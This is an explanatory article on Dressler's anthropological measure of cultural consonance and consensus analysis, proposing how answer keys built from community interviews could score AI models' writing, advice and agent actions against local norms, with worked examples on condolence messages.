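# Cultural consonance as a measure of how closely an AI model's behaviour matches community norms

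## What cultural consonance measures

Cultural consonance is an anthropological measure of how closely a person's conduct follows their community's shared expectations. William Dressler, an anthropologist at the University of Alabama, developed it with Brazilian colleagues in the 1990s while studying how culture affects health. *Cultural Consonance and Health* defines it as the degree to which individuals approximate, in their beliefs and behaviour, the prototypes "encoded in shared cultural models". A prototype is a community's idea of a good example of something, such as a good family, and a consonance score measures how close each person comes to that idea.

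A cultural consonance score is useful because people can know what their community expects and still live otherwise. *A Longitudinal Study of Cultural Consonance, Personal Agency, and Psychological Distress* (Dressler, Balieiro and dos Santos, 2024) reports that residents of one Brazilian city agreed strongly, across social classes, about which goals matter in adult life. They differed much more in how far they had reached those goals, which interviews about norms alone would not have shown.

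An AI model (a language model, or an agent built on one) can show a similar gap. It may answer questions about a country's manners correctly and then draft an email that people there would find rude. Anthropologists have spent three decades measuring how closely people follow their community's norms, and much of their procedure could in principle apply to what an AI model writes and does.

### Culture as something people know

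The measure rests on a cognitive theory of culture. Dressler, Balieiro and dos Santos (2018), in *What You Know, What You Do, and How You Feel*, start from the anthropologist Ward Goodenough's definition of culture as whatever one must know to function in a given social setting. On this view, people learn such knowledge from one another, and it lets them make sense of what others do and act in ways others can understand.

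People organise this knowledge by topic. A *cultural domain* is a sphere of life that people in a community talk about as one thing, such as family life or politeness to strangers. A *cultural model* is their shared understanding of that domain, including what counts as a good or proper example of it. *The Domestication of Machismo in Brazil* describes cultural models as ranging from everyday activities, such as eating in a restaurant, to religious devotion. Each person's understanding differs somewhat from the shared model. In an example from Dressler and colleagues, American students tend to share a cultural model of food, based on how to put a meal together and how healthy the ingredients are, but regional and family habits add details unique to each student.

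The other terms are easiest to see in a domain that the Brazilian studies call lifestyle. In Ribeirão Preto, a city in the interior of São Paulo state, the researchers asked residents which possessions and pastimes a person needs for a good life. Other residents then rated the items on a four-point scale for their importance "to people in general, in this community", rather than by what they personally wanted.

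The researchers use these ratings to compute an *answer key*, an estimate of the community's answers that gives more weight to respondents who agree more with the rest. Dressler prints one with 32 items. A house of one's own and a stove tie for the highest score at 3.92, followed by studying at 3.86. A car scores 3.16, a mobile phone 2.41, and a microwave oven 1.51, the lowest.

*Cultural competence* is how closely someone's stated view of what the community expects matches the answer key. A resident who puts the house near the top and the microwave near the bottom has high competence, whatever they own. *Cultural consonance* is how closely the person's actual conduct follows the answer key, however they would rate the items. Dressler gives the example of a survey respondent who had a stove, a refrigerator, a telephone and time for sport and church, but no house, no car and no time to rest.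 The respondent had nine of the 18 items that counted towards the score, which gives a consonance of 0.50.

"Conduct" here includes owning things, such as a refrigerator. A low score is not evidence that someone rejects the norm. Dressler and colleagues think that most people know fairly well what their community considers ideal but differ in their ability to put it into practice, partly because of money and social position.

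"Cultural competence" has a different meaning in some AI research. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for an AI system's ability to adapt as an interaction evolves, and calls factual knowledge "cultural awareness". In anthropology, cultural competence covers only knowledge of the answer key, so an AI model could have high competence in that sense without adapting to anyone.

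### From agreement to conduct

*Cultural Consensus and Cultural Consonance* (Dressler, 2020) dates the idea of cultural models to the 1970s. For some years anthropologists had no systematic way to check whether a group shared a cultural model. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) provided one with *consensus analysis*, a statistical procedure that tests whether respondents draw on a single cultural model and estimates its content.

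An old problem in fieldwork is that when informants disagree, an anthropologist who does not know the right answers cannot tell which informants to believe. Romney and colleagues proposed using agreement as evidence of knowledge. If tennis players and people who have never played take a quiz about tennis, the players' answers will match one another more often, because the players draw on the same knowledge while the others guess. A researcher who knows nothing about tennis can therefore use the pattern of agreement to estimate how much each person knows, and then give the knowledgeable people more weight in working out the answers.

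Agreement might reflect luck or shared error. The anthropologist James Boster found some evidence against luck when he walked Aguaruna informants through their gardens and asked what kind of manioc each plant was. The people who agreed most with everyone else also gave the most consistent answers when he tested them again, which lucky guessers would not have done.

Consensus analysis covers only what people know. Dressler's group studied what people do with that knowledge, beginning in Ribeirão Preto in 1991 with a study of blood pressure that covered lifestyle and social support, meaning whom people turn to when they have a problem. The concept of cultural consonance followed in 1996. The group ran further large studies in 2001 and 2011, and over time added family life, national identity, and work and education. They sampled four neighbourhoods, from a former squatter settlement to a gated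 community of doctors and business owners, so that they would have a chance of detecting a norm specific to one class.

*Measuring Cultural Consonance* (Dressler, Borges and colleagues, 2005) describes every step from ethnographic interviews to a score for each individual. The answer keys changed little over ten years. When the group repeated the interviews in 2011 with new people, the results for three of the four original domains correlated with those of 2001 at above 0.90, and those for social support at 0.84. The group uses this to justify scoring people in 2011 on the scales it had built a decade earlier. It would be rash to expect norms for, say, online conversation to be as stable.

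### Why one group sets the norms and another is scored

Measuring consonance takes two stages, and Dressler's group normally used different people for each. The first stage establishes the shared norms against which people are later scored. In 2001, 43 residents listed what belongs to each domain, 40 sorted the resulting items into groups, and 66 rated or ranked them. The researchers then wrote a questionnaire about respondents' own lives, using the items that the interviews had shown to matter. In the second stage, they gave it to a new sample, which in the 2011 study was 477 adults from randomly selected households.

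Dressler and colleagues give a logical reason and a practical one for using separate samples. The logical reason is that consonance scores come mostly from self-reports, and someone who has just explained in an interview that a good family is close and well organised may then describe their own family in the same words. Using separate samples prevents this. The practical reason is that asking both kinds of question about five domains would make the interview very long and tiring.

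When different people answer the two sets of questions, researchers can't check whether the people who know the norms best are also the ones who follow them. For the 2018 paper, the group therefore went back to 64 people from the larger survey and asked them both sets, with questions about background and psychological state in between to limit the influence of one set on answers to the other.

### Whose yardstick it is

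Cultural consonance is one of several related ideas, including "cultural fit" and "intersubjective culture", that treat individuals as matching their surrounding culture imperfectly. According to Dressler and colleagues, these ideas differ mainly in how researchers measure the match. Consonance differs from the others in using a standard that members of the community define, an approach that anthropologists call *emic*. For example, the investigators assume that they do not know what a good family is in Ribeirão Preto until residents have described one.

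Dressler's group chose several of its domains because earlier theory linked them to health, and argues that this is acceptable as long as the domain also proves to matter locally. Researchers can therefore choose a domain, but the community decides what goes into it and how much each item counts. The community's control is the measure's most attractive feature for evaluating AI models, because it keeps developers from judging a model by their own guesses about what users in a distant town consider polite.

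### Putting an AI model in the respondent's place

The proposed application scores an AI model instead of an individual, using the norms of the communities it serves. Suppose an employer gives its staff an AI model that helps them write to bereaved colleagues. Members of the community list what such a message should contain and avoid, others rate the items, and consensus analysis turns the ratings into an answer key. An evaluator measures the model's competence by asking it to rate the same items as the community would, and its consonance by having it write the messages and checking them against the answer key.

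Contamination is also a concern with AI models. A model that has just rated the items still has them in its context when it starts to write, so the two tasks should be run in separate conversations. With an AI model, the evaluator can read the outputs directly instead of relying on self-report. Low scores also need a different explanation. Many residents of Ribeirão Preto scored low because they could not afford a car, but a lack of money cannot explain why an AI model omits a condolence.

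Evidence suggests that conduct needs to be measured separately from knowledge of norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that several AI models predicted a population's consensus on everyday norms more accurately than the vast majority of individual people. In *The Culture Within* (2026), AI models that knew only which country a situation belonged to picked the documented behaviour from a set of options in 75.6 to 87.3 per cent of cases, but their free responses matched it in only 58.2 to 74.5 per cent. Some of that difference may arise because a list of options makes guessing easier, but a deployed AI model rarely gets such a list.

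As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a cultural consonance score for an AI model. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used the closest method in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applying consensus analysis to ten AI models as if they were members of a community. They pooled the models' answers with those of human respondents to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, in ten countries, and computed competence scores for both. Their prompts asked how someone from the country would answer, so the results cover stated views but not conduct. The survey is also an awkward source of norms because some of its questions are not about how people are expected to behave. For example, it asks how often a family has gone without food and how many officials the respondent believes are corrupt.

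*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) does score conduct, but against norms taken from existing collections. AI models conversed with simulated characters from five countries, and an AI judge decided whether the models had kept to the relevant norm. People from those countries checked a sample of the scenarios and found 96 per cent of them acceptable and plausible. This is good evidence that the scenarios are realistic, but rather weak evidence that people there share the norm behind each one.

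Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, compared AI models' free-form advice with that of guests on a long-running Danish radio programme, across 3,023 dilemmas, most of them sent in by listeners. This standard at least comes from Danes talking about Danish life. But three guests are not a sample of the community, and nobody tested whether the community would agree with them. The guests are also often well-known people who, as Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge, may avoid controversial opinions on air.

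Testing for agreement matters because the measure depends on it. Romney and colleagues' first assumption for consensus analysis is "common truth", meaning that one fixed answer key applies to every informant. The assumption held in Ribeirão Preto, where the researchers looked for differences by neighbourhood, age and gender and found only small ones within a single cultural model for each domain.

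The users of an AI model may be far more varied than the residents of one Brazilian city, and grouping them by country does not produce groups that agree. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Whose Norms?* that human judgments varied even in same-country contexts, and concluded that no fixed national label captures them. If users hold two or more different answer keys for the same domain, they share no single expectation that the model's behaviour could match, and a single consonance score has no clear meaning.

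## Establishing a community's norms

Before scoring an AI model against a community's norms, researchers have to find out what those norms are. Dressler's group did this in Ribeirão Preto with three kinds of interview. Residents began by naming whatever came to mind and ended by rating or ranking the items on a fixed list. The group then tested statistically whether residents agreed.

### Free lists

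A free list is a short interview in which someone names everything they can think of on a topic. Dressler and colleagues asked 43 residents to make one for each domain. For national identity, for example, they asked what makes Brazilians Brazilian. The pooled answers for one domain often contained more than 100 terms.

That is too many for anyone to rate carefully, so the researchers merged synonyms and kept the 20 to 40 most salient terms in each domain. Salience depends on how many people name a term and how early it comes in their lists. If two terms are each named by half the respondents, the one they name earlier scores higher. In their 2024 paper, Dressler and colleagues describe a simpler rule. They kept a term if at least 10 per cent of the 43 people had used it, which means at least five people.

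Dressler prints two of the resulting lists. The lifestyle list has 42 terms, including a refrigerator, a second home in the country and bingo. The family life list has 24, 11 of which are faults, such as fighting, addiction and self-centredness. Faults would matter just as much in the example of an AI model that helps staff write to bereaved colleagues, because a condolence message can go wrong through what it includes as well as what it leaves out. The free-list question should therefore ask both what a message should include and what it should avoid.

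Researchers can't keep interviewing until new terms stop appearing, because someone will always think of another. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, propose that researchers aim to find the most salient items instead of all of them. For this, 43 lists should be plenty. If one person in ten would name an item, the chance that 43 randomly chosen people all fail to name it is 0.9 to the power of 43, or about 1 per cent. For an item that one person in a hundred would name, the chance is 65 per cent, but such an item would rarely have been kept.

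Respondents making free lists have little reason to mention a mistake that no colleague has ever made, such as leaving a bracketed placeholder where the dead person's name should be. This omission is more serious when evaluating AI models than people, because the models do make such mistakes. An evaluator could reduce the problem by showing some respondents a sample of the models' real outputs after they have finished their lists, and asking what is wrong with the outputs.

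### Pile sorts and ratings

Next, 40 residents sorted the terms for each domain into piles by which ones belonged together, using as many piles as they liked. The researchers used the piles to make a map that places terms close together if people often grouped them. The map for family life has clusters that Dressler labels "affective climate", "family organization", "violence/addiction" and "lack of education". Overall, the characteristics also run across the map from more to less important for having a family.

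In the pile sorts, residents grouped the terms in every domain partly by how important they were. For lifestyle, they spoke of what one needs *para ter uma vida*, "in order to have a life". The researchers therefore asked the next respondents about importance. If staff instead sorted the possible contents of a condolence message mainly by how well the writer knows the recipient, one scale of importance for all messages would be a mistake, and the evaluator would do better to treat messages to close colleagues and to distant ones as separate domains.

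Finally, 66 residents judged the importance of each term. They rated the terms for lifestyle and national identity on a four-point scale, and ranked the terms for family life and social support. Ranking prevents a respondent from calling everything very important, but it is laborious when the list is long.

Updating the results later took less work. For the 2011 study, the researchers recruited 40 people, ten from each neighbourhood. Instead of collecting full free lists again, they showed participants the existing items and asked whether anything was missing. The participants had nothing to add, and the researchers then repeated the sorting, rating and ranking. An evaluator could run the same quick check to keep an answer key up to date.

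### Why respondents describe the community

The method depends on the instruction to think of importance "to people in general, in this community", because consensus analysis treats each respondent as an informant who may be right or wrong about something outside themselves. Someone who says they personally dislike going to bars cannot be wrong in that sense. Romney and colleagues state that their procedure is meant for shared beliefs, and that data on individual preferences would need a different statistical model.

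The wording also keeps the norm separate from the respondent's own life. A resident of Ribeirão Preto who never goes to church can still report that people there consider churchgoing important. Deriving the norms from what people do or want, and then scoring their conduct against those norms, would be circular.

Reusing an existing survey of personal values, such as the World Values Survey, which Pothugunta and Lalor used, would be much cheaper than conducting new interviews. These surveys already cover many countries, but most of their questions are about the respondent's own views. Suppose that 30 per cent of an employer's staff like formal condolence letters, while 95 per cent know that a bereaved colleague will expect one. A survey of personal values would show that formality is unpopular, and an AI model that followed it would write a casual note when the colleague expects a formal letter.

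An evaluator could run consensus analysis on data from a values survey, and it might show strong agreement. But the competence scores would measure how typical a person's tastes are rather than how well they know the norms. Dressler and colleagues similarly distinguish culture, as shared knowledge, from values and attitudes. A values survey also contains only the items its designers thought of. It could still help an evaluator decide which topics to study, or which regions to sample separately.

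Personal and communal views probably differ most on contested subjects. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* applied consensus analysis to the answers of 392 people. Many people may hold opinions on women's empowerment that differ from what they believe their neighbours expect, and an average of private opinions would miss those expectations.

### How consensus analysis finds the answer key

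In *Cultural consensus analysis*, Bernard compares the procedure to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most. The analysis identifies these people by how much they agree with everyone else.

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each respondent and a column for each item. The researcher compares every pair of rows (2,145 pairs for 66 respondents) and records how far the two people agree. For yes/no questions, agreement is the share of matching answers, corrected for guessing. For ratings, it is the correlation between the two people's ratings across all items. The results fill a square table, called the agreement matrix, with the respondents along both sides.

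If people agree only because they know the same answers, the agreement between any two of them should equal the product of their competences. The software therefore gives each person a number, chosen so that the products for each pair come as close as possible to the 2,145 observed agreements. Statisticians call this set of numbers a factor. Here the numbers are the competence scores, which normally lie between 0 and 1.

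One set of numbers may fit badly, so the researcher has to check whether a second pattern of agreement remains. An eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement a factor accounts for, and the eigenvalue ratio is the first eigenvalue divided by the second. Researchers customarily take a ratio of 3 or more as a sign of one shared cultural model, but that threshold does not come from the theory. Romney and colleagues say only that the first factor should be "several times as large" as the next. They also require every competence score to be positive and the remaining eigenvalues to be small and to tail off slowly.

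The choice of threshold can decide whether a study finds consensus. In *Emotions in "the world"*, American and Belgian participants judged how often certain situations occur and how strongly they provoke anger or shame. For the anger situations, the ratio was 6.5 among Belgians and exactly 3.0 among Americans. The researchers accepted any ratio of 3 or larger and concluded that each group had a shared view. The West Bank researchers required a ratio greater than 3.0, so the American result would not have met their threshold.

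*Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* also counts competence scores that fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and measures how far the observed agreement between pairs differs from what the consensus model predicts. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, offer another test of fit that does not depend on the relative size of the eigenvalues. It seems wise to report at least one such check alongside the eigenvalue ratio, since the ratio can look acceptable when the model fits particular people poorly.

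If the agreement passes these tests, the last step is to compute the answer key by averaging the ratings, weighted by each respondent's competence score. Dressler and colleagues describe the result as the answers that a reasonably knowledgeable member of the society would give.

### The three assumptions

The procedure works only under three assumptions. The first is common truth, the requirement of one answer key for everyone.

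The second assumption is that respondents make errors independently. Two people may agree because both know the answer, but not because they discussed the question or copied each other's mistakes. Researchers therefore interview people separately. Romney and colleagues point out that if the assumption holds, two people's answers will be correlated when recorded as "true" or "false", but the correlation will almost vanish when the answers are marked right or wrong.

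Consensus analysis assumes that respondents make their mistakes independently, so AI models cannot stand in for human respondents. Repeated answers from one AI model come from the same training and will share its mistakes. Different AI models may also have learned from much of the same text, and so share mistakes too. The analysis would treat these shared mistakes as evidence of knowledge, and could show strong agreement on norms that nobody in the community holds.

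The third assumption is that the questions come from one domain, so that a person who knows the answers to some of them will tend to know the rest. Strictly, Romney and colleagues assume that all the questions are equally difficult for any one person. In their simulations, even fairly large departures from this did little harm. However, they warn that a few questions may be so unlike the others that the inferred answers to them are wrong, and they advise against relying too heavily on the result for any single question.

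The simplest version of the mathematics also requires that people who do not know an answer guess without favouring "yes" or "no". If two respondents know nothing and answer "yes" to everything, they match on every question, and the formula gives them perfect competence. The West Bank researchers avoided this problem by measuring agreement by covariance instead of by matches.

### A worked example with three people

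Yes/no questions show most clearly how agreement can reveal competence. Let D be a person's competence, defined as the probability that they know the answer to a question. If they don't know it, they guess and are right half the time.

Two people with competences D₁ and D₂ both know the answer with probability D₁ × D₂, and then they always match. In all other cases at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other person's answer half the time, whatever that answer is. The expected proportion of matching answers, M, is therefore:

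M = D₁D₂ + ½(1 − D₁D₂)

Multiplying by two and rearranging gives:

2M − 1 = D₁D₂

The left-hand side contains only what a researcher can count. The formula also gives sensible values at the extremes. Two people who always guess match half the time, which gives a product of 0, and two people who know every answer always match, which gives a product of 1.

Suppose that three members of staff each answer 100 yes/no questions about condolence messages, such as whether the message should offer practical help. Persons 1 and 2 give the same answer to 86 of them, persons 1 and 3 to 77, and persons 2 and 3 to 74. The formula turns these proportions into three products:

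- D₁D₂ = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72
- D₁D₃ = 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54
- D₂D₃ = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48

Multiplying 0.72 by 0.54 and dividing by 0.48 gives 0.81, the square of D₁, so person 1's competence is 0.9. Dividing 0.72 and 0.54 by 0.9 gives 0.8 for person 2 and 0.6 for person 3. The researcher can calculate all three competences without knowing the correct answer to any question.

With only three people, there are three equations and three unknowns, so the numbers fit perfectly and leave no way to test the assumptions. Four people give six equations for four unknowns. The 66 residents in Ribeirão Preto gave 2,145 equations for 66 unknowns, so the quality of the fit can be used to test the assumptions. Counts also vary by chance. With 100 questions, the standard error of the 0.72 in this example is about 0.07.

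The next step uses the competences to estimate the answer to each question. Person 1 knows 90 per cent of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so they are right 95 per cent of the time and wrong 5 per cent of the time. They are therefore 19 times as likely to give an answer if it is correct as if it is wrong. For a person with competence D, this ratio is (1 + D) / (1 − D), which gives 9 for person 2 and 4 for person 3. Someone who only guesses has a ratio of 1, so their answer is no evidence of which answer is correct.

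Suppose that person 1 says yes, the message should offer practical help, and the other two say no. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "no" are 9 × 4 / 19, or about 1.9 to 1. That is a probability of about 65 per cent. The other possible votes give very different odds:

| People answering "yes" | Headcount | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 to 0 for "yes" | 684 to 1 for "yes" |
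| 1 and 2 | 2 to 1 for "yes" | about 43 to 1 for "yes" |
| 1 and 3 | 2 to 1 for "yes" | about 8.4 to 1 for "yes" |
| 1 only | 2 to 1 for "no" | about 1.9 to 1 for "no" |

The weighted answer matches the majority's in every row, but weighting also shows how much confidence each majority deserves. A headcount treats all three two-to-one votes alike, although their odds range from 1.9 to 43. A headcount is the right method only if everyone is equally competent. If all three people had the group's average competence of about 0.77, two votes against one would give odds of 7.6 to 1. A headcount therefore makes the vote against person 1 look much more decisive than it is.

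Weighting can also overturn a majority. If person 2's competence were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the odds would be 19 to 16 (4 × 4) in favour of "yes", and person 1's answer would narrowly prevail over the others'.

### Testing the method where the answers are known

Romney and colleagues checked the procedure by asking 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, 40 true/false questions on general knowledge. They estimated each student's competence solely from agreement among the students' answers and compared it with the student's actual score, corrected for guessing. The correlation was 0.93. In two multiple-choice examinations, it was 0.978 for the history of psychology and 0.89 for the psychology of humour.

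They then tried to recover the answers from only four students, two strong and two weak. The weighted answers were right for 37 of the 40 questions. The four students split evenly on ten questions, so a majority vote could not have settled them, but weighting produced the right answer to seven. On another question, the strongest student answered "true" and the other three answered "false". The odds came out almost exactly even, because the strongest student's answer carried about as much weight as the other three combined.

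Using all 41 students' answers, the method got one question wrong. Most of the students believed that an actor named Burton had starred in *Spartacus*, and no weighting scheme can correct an error that most of the knowledgeable people share. The risk is smaller with norms, because a widely shared belief that a message should offer help does much to make that the norm. But people can also be wrong about what their neighbours expect, and consensus analysis cannot detect this if most of them are wrong in the same way.

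### How many people to ask

The required sample is small if people know the domain well. Romney and colleagues calculated it for a researcher who wants to settle at least 95 per cent of a set of true/false questions, with at least 99 per cent certainty about each answer accepted. The researcher needs nine people if their average competence is 0.7, and 23 if it is 0.5. Romney and colleagues describe these figures as minimums and a rough guide.

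Romney and colleagues say they can use fewer respondents than the hundreds that designers of psychological tests often want, because they need to find only one correct answer to each question, in domains where people agree strongly. They also found that about five true/false questions were needed to match the reliability of one fill-in-the-blank question.

These calculations assume that there is one answer key, and a sample large enough to estimate it may be far too small to reveal that some people follow another. If a tenth of the community has different norms, a random sample of nine people has a 39 per cent chance of including none of them. With 66 people, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. For an AI model with a wide range of users, researchers should choose a sample large enough to detect such differences, and the minimum for a single answer key will seldom be enough.

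### When agreement is modest

Agreement in Ribeirão Preto was strong for lifestyle, social support and family life, but fairly modest for national identity and for work and education. When Dressler and colleagues re-interviewed 64 residents, average competence was 0.80 for family life but only 0.41 for national identity. Agreement between two people is roughly the product of their competences, so these averages imply typical correlations between respondents of about 0.64 and 0.17. Romney and colleagues suspected that their assumptions fail when the average correlation falls much below 0.3, although they were writing about simpler question formats than a four-point scale.

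A larger sample can partly make up for weak agreement. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate how reliable an average is, gives a reliability of about 0.93 for 66 people who agree as loosely as respondents did on national identity, and 0.94 for nine people who agree as closely as they did on family life. A researcher who repeated the interviews with 66 more people who agree this loosely would therefore get much the same average.

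But an average can be stable even when the norm is weak. Modest consensus may mean that many people do not know what others expect, or that they know opinions differ. An evaluator would have to go back to the interviews to find out which. In either case, it would be unfair to mark an AI model down heavily for departing from an expectation that the community holds only loosely.

### Signs of a badly chosen domain

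Sometimes people fail to agree because the researcher has picked a topic that the community does not treat as a single topic. Early on, the free lists may have few terms in common, or the pile sorts may show no dimension that runs through the whole set. National identity in Ribeirão Preto looks like a borderline case. The items included friendliness, a love of carnival and a supposed readiness to take advantage of others, but in later survey questions, only the unflattering items formed a consistent scale.

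Romney and colleagues give a clearer example, from an urban community in Guatemala where Weller had asked about 27 diseases. People there agreed strongly on which were contagious. The first factor accounted for 69 per cent of the variance and the second for 8 per cent, a ratio of more than 8 to 1, and all 24 informants said that measles was contagious. Weller also asked which diseases need a "hot" remedy and which a "cold" one, a distinction that many writers had treated as a basic part of Latin American folk medicine. On that question, the first two factors accounted for 23 and 20 per cent of the variance. Eleven of the 23 informants had negative scores on the first factor, and the full group divided 13 to 10 on measles.

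The Guatemalan data show that a ratio below 3 to 1 does not necessarily mean a group has more than one correct answer, although *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* advises that researchers can assume it does. Romney and colleagues considered whether the informants belonged to two cultures with different ideas about remedies, and analysed the 12 people with positive scores separately. Even these 12 did not share a single pattern, as their first two factors accounted for 24 and 22 per cent. More likely, the informants had no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

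The designers of an AI evaluation could easily make the same mistake as those earlier writers. They might take a rule from an etiquette guide or an existing collection of norms and penalise an AI model for breaking it, when the community has no common view on it. A few dozen interviews would reveal the problem, but would not show that the rule is a myth everywhere. Romney and colleagues recommend repeating the hot–cold study in other societies, in case its failure was specific to the group that Weller interviewed.

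## Scoring an AI model's outputs against the norms

An answer key gives an evaluator a list of norms and the importance of each. Scoring a person against this list is fairly simple, because a resident of Ribeirão Preto has one household and one family to describe. An AI model produces a huge number of outputs, such as conversations, drafts, advice and purchases, for different people, so the evaluator has to choose which outputs to sample before scoring the model.

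### What counts as an AI model's conduct

Much of the Brazilian questionnaire has no equivalent for an AI model. Dressler and colleagues asked people about 14 possessions and seven leisure activities, and whether they agreed with statements such as "In my family we feel close to one another". An AI model would answer these questions, but it has no household, possessions or family for the answers to describe. Without those items, only what the model writes and does is left to score.

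An AI model's manner towards its user can be wrong without being rude. *We Politely Insist* (2025) gives examples from *taarof*, the Persian etiquette of ritual offers and refusals. In one, the prompt tells the AI model to play an employee of an Iranian company, and a co-worker offers to share lunch. The AI model thanked the co-worker and accepted at once, although taarof calls for declining first.

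AI models also give advice about how people should behave. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) discusses an Egyptian norm that guests leave a little food on the plate to show that the host has provided plenty. An AI model can't follow this norm itself, but it can lead a visitor to break it by advising them to finish their food. Evaluating advice also makes it possible to score some of the domains that dropped out. An AI model has no household goods of its own, but a couple setting up home in Ribeirão Preto might ask it what to buy first, and an evaluator could compare its suggestions with the lifestyle answer key.

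When an AI model drafts something for a user to send, such as a condolence message, the relevant norms are the ones that apply to the user. The recipient will judge the user by the message and may never learn that an AI model wrote it.

Finally, an AI model can act as an agent that shops, posts and makes bookings for someone. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 test in which agents had violation rates of over 40 per cent while shopping online and using discussion forums. AI models did significantly better when not acting as agents. The models in that test are long out of date, but the difference is a good reason to score actions separately from words.

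*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer, stricter test of actions. It placed AI models as newcomers in simulated cafés and shops with an unstated rule, such as which door to leave by. Anyone who broke the rule received a visible red cross. After 200 steps of watching and trying, the AI model had to run errands without breaking the rule once. Claude Opus 5 did best. It completed 95.7 per cent of its goals but succeeded in only 55.3 per cent of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0 per cent, and in 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the rule.

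Li and colleagues made the rules arbitrary so that no AI model could know them from training. Their results therefore do not show how well a model follows any real community's norms. But their all-or-nothing scoring seems right for agents, because an agent that pushes into a queue once has still annoyed somebody, even if it queues properly nine other times.

### Norms between people and norms for an AI model

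Cheng and colleagues classify norms by six features: the culture; the situation; who is interacting; whether the norm concerns behaviour, belief or language; whether it is worded as a command or a description; and whether law or informal expectation enforces it. The most useful feature for scoring is who is interacting. Some norms, such as a Singaporean norm of addressing the eldest in the household politely, apply only between people. Others apply between a user and an AI model. A Canadian norm against raising someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited applies in both cases.

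People may expect different manners from an AI model than from a person. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people relaxed expectations such as reciprocity when dealing with AI, and note that people may want an AI model to be more deferential than a human would be. To score an AI model's manner towards users, the evaluator therefore needs a separate answer key, drawn from interviews that ask how an AI model should address people in this community. Existing collections of norms offer little help because they mainly cover norms between people. A community may well not have settled what it expects of AI models yet, in which case consensus analysis should show weak agreement.

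Cheng and colleagues ask whether a response encourages, validates or justifies the user breaking a norm between people, and whether the response itself breaks a norm between user and AI model. Neither question quite fits a draft condolence message, because the AI model is neither advising the user nor being impolite to them. It would be better to ask whether the message would break a norm between sender and recipient if the user sent it unchanged.

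### Dressler's three ways of scoring

Dressler and colleagues scored different domains in different ways, and each has an analogue for an AI model's outputs.

The lifestyle score is a proportion, like the earlier nine items out of 18, and counts only items rated at least "somewhat important" in the answer key. The 64 re-interviewed residents averaged 83 per cent. An evaluator could calculate the proportion of the more important norms that an AI model keeps. A household either has a stove or does not, but an AI model may offer help in one message and leave it out of the next, so the evaluator has to sample many outputs for each norm. The evaluator can then either average the results or decide how often the AI model must keep a norm for it to count.

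For social support, residents ranked seven possible sources of help, such as family, a friend or a fellow church member, for each of nine problems. Each resident's score was the correlation between their ranking and the community's. An evaluator could score an AI model's advice the same way, by describing the same problems to it many times, ranking the sources by how often it recommends them, and correlating that ranking with the community's. For a list of norms, the evaluator could correlate how often the AI model keeps each norm with how important the norm is.

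For family life, residents rated their agreement with 18 statements on a four-point scale, and the researchers weighted each answer by the item's rank in the answer key. They reversed the scoring for statements where agreement meant a departure from the ideal, such as "Sometimes I wish my family were more organized". The equivalent score for an AI model is an average of how often it keeps each norm, weighted by importance, with the scoring reversed for things an output should avoid.

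### Five norms, four scores

Suppose that an answer key for condolence messages contains five norms, with importance on a scale from 0 to 3. For each norm, the evaluator collects 20 messages to which it applies and counts how many conform:

| Norm | Importance | Conforming outputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who died | 3 | 19 of 20 | 0.95 |
| Leave out work deadlines | 2.5 | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |
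| Offer practical help | 2 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 |
| Assume nothing about the recipient's religion | 1.5 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |
| End with a formal closing | 1 | 12 of 20 | 0.60 |

The simple mean of the five rates is 0.75, which is how often the AI model keeps a norm on this list if every norm counts equally.

The weighted mean multiplies each rate by the norm's importance and divides the total by the sum of the importance scores:

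(3 × 0.95 + 2.5 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.60) / 10 = 0.79

The weighted score measures how much the AI model delivers of what the community cares about. It is higher than the simple mean because the model is most reliable on the two most important norms.

The rank correlation shows whether the AI model is most reliable where the community cares most. It compares the order of the norms by importance with their order by rate. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by importance, and 1, 2, 5, 3 and 4 by rate. The differences are 0, 0, 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 6, so the standard formula gives 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.70.

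The last score is the share of norms that the AI model follows at least 80 per cent of the time, which is three out of five, or 0.60. It shows how many of the norms a user can mostly rely on the model to follow.

A change in the AI model's behaviour can lower some of these scores and leave others unchanged. If the model named the dead person in only 10 messages and offered help in 19, the simple mean and the share of reliable norms would stay the same, but the weighted mean would fall to about 0.75 and the rank correlation would fall from 0.70 to −0.10.

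The rank correlation should never be reported alone, because it doesn't measure how often the AI model keeps the norms overall. It would still be 0.70 if all five rates were a fifth of their present values. An AI model that kept every norm every time would have no score, because its rates would all be equal and couldn't be ranked.

The share of reliable norms has a different weakness, which is that a single output can change it sharply. One more failure on the religion norm would lower its rate to 0.75 and cut the score from 0.60 to 0.40, while the simple mean would fall by only 0.01. Chance alone could easily cause this, because an AI model whose true rate for a norm is exactly 80 per cent will show fewer than 16 successes in a sample of 20 outputs about 37 per cent of the time.

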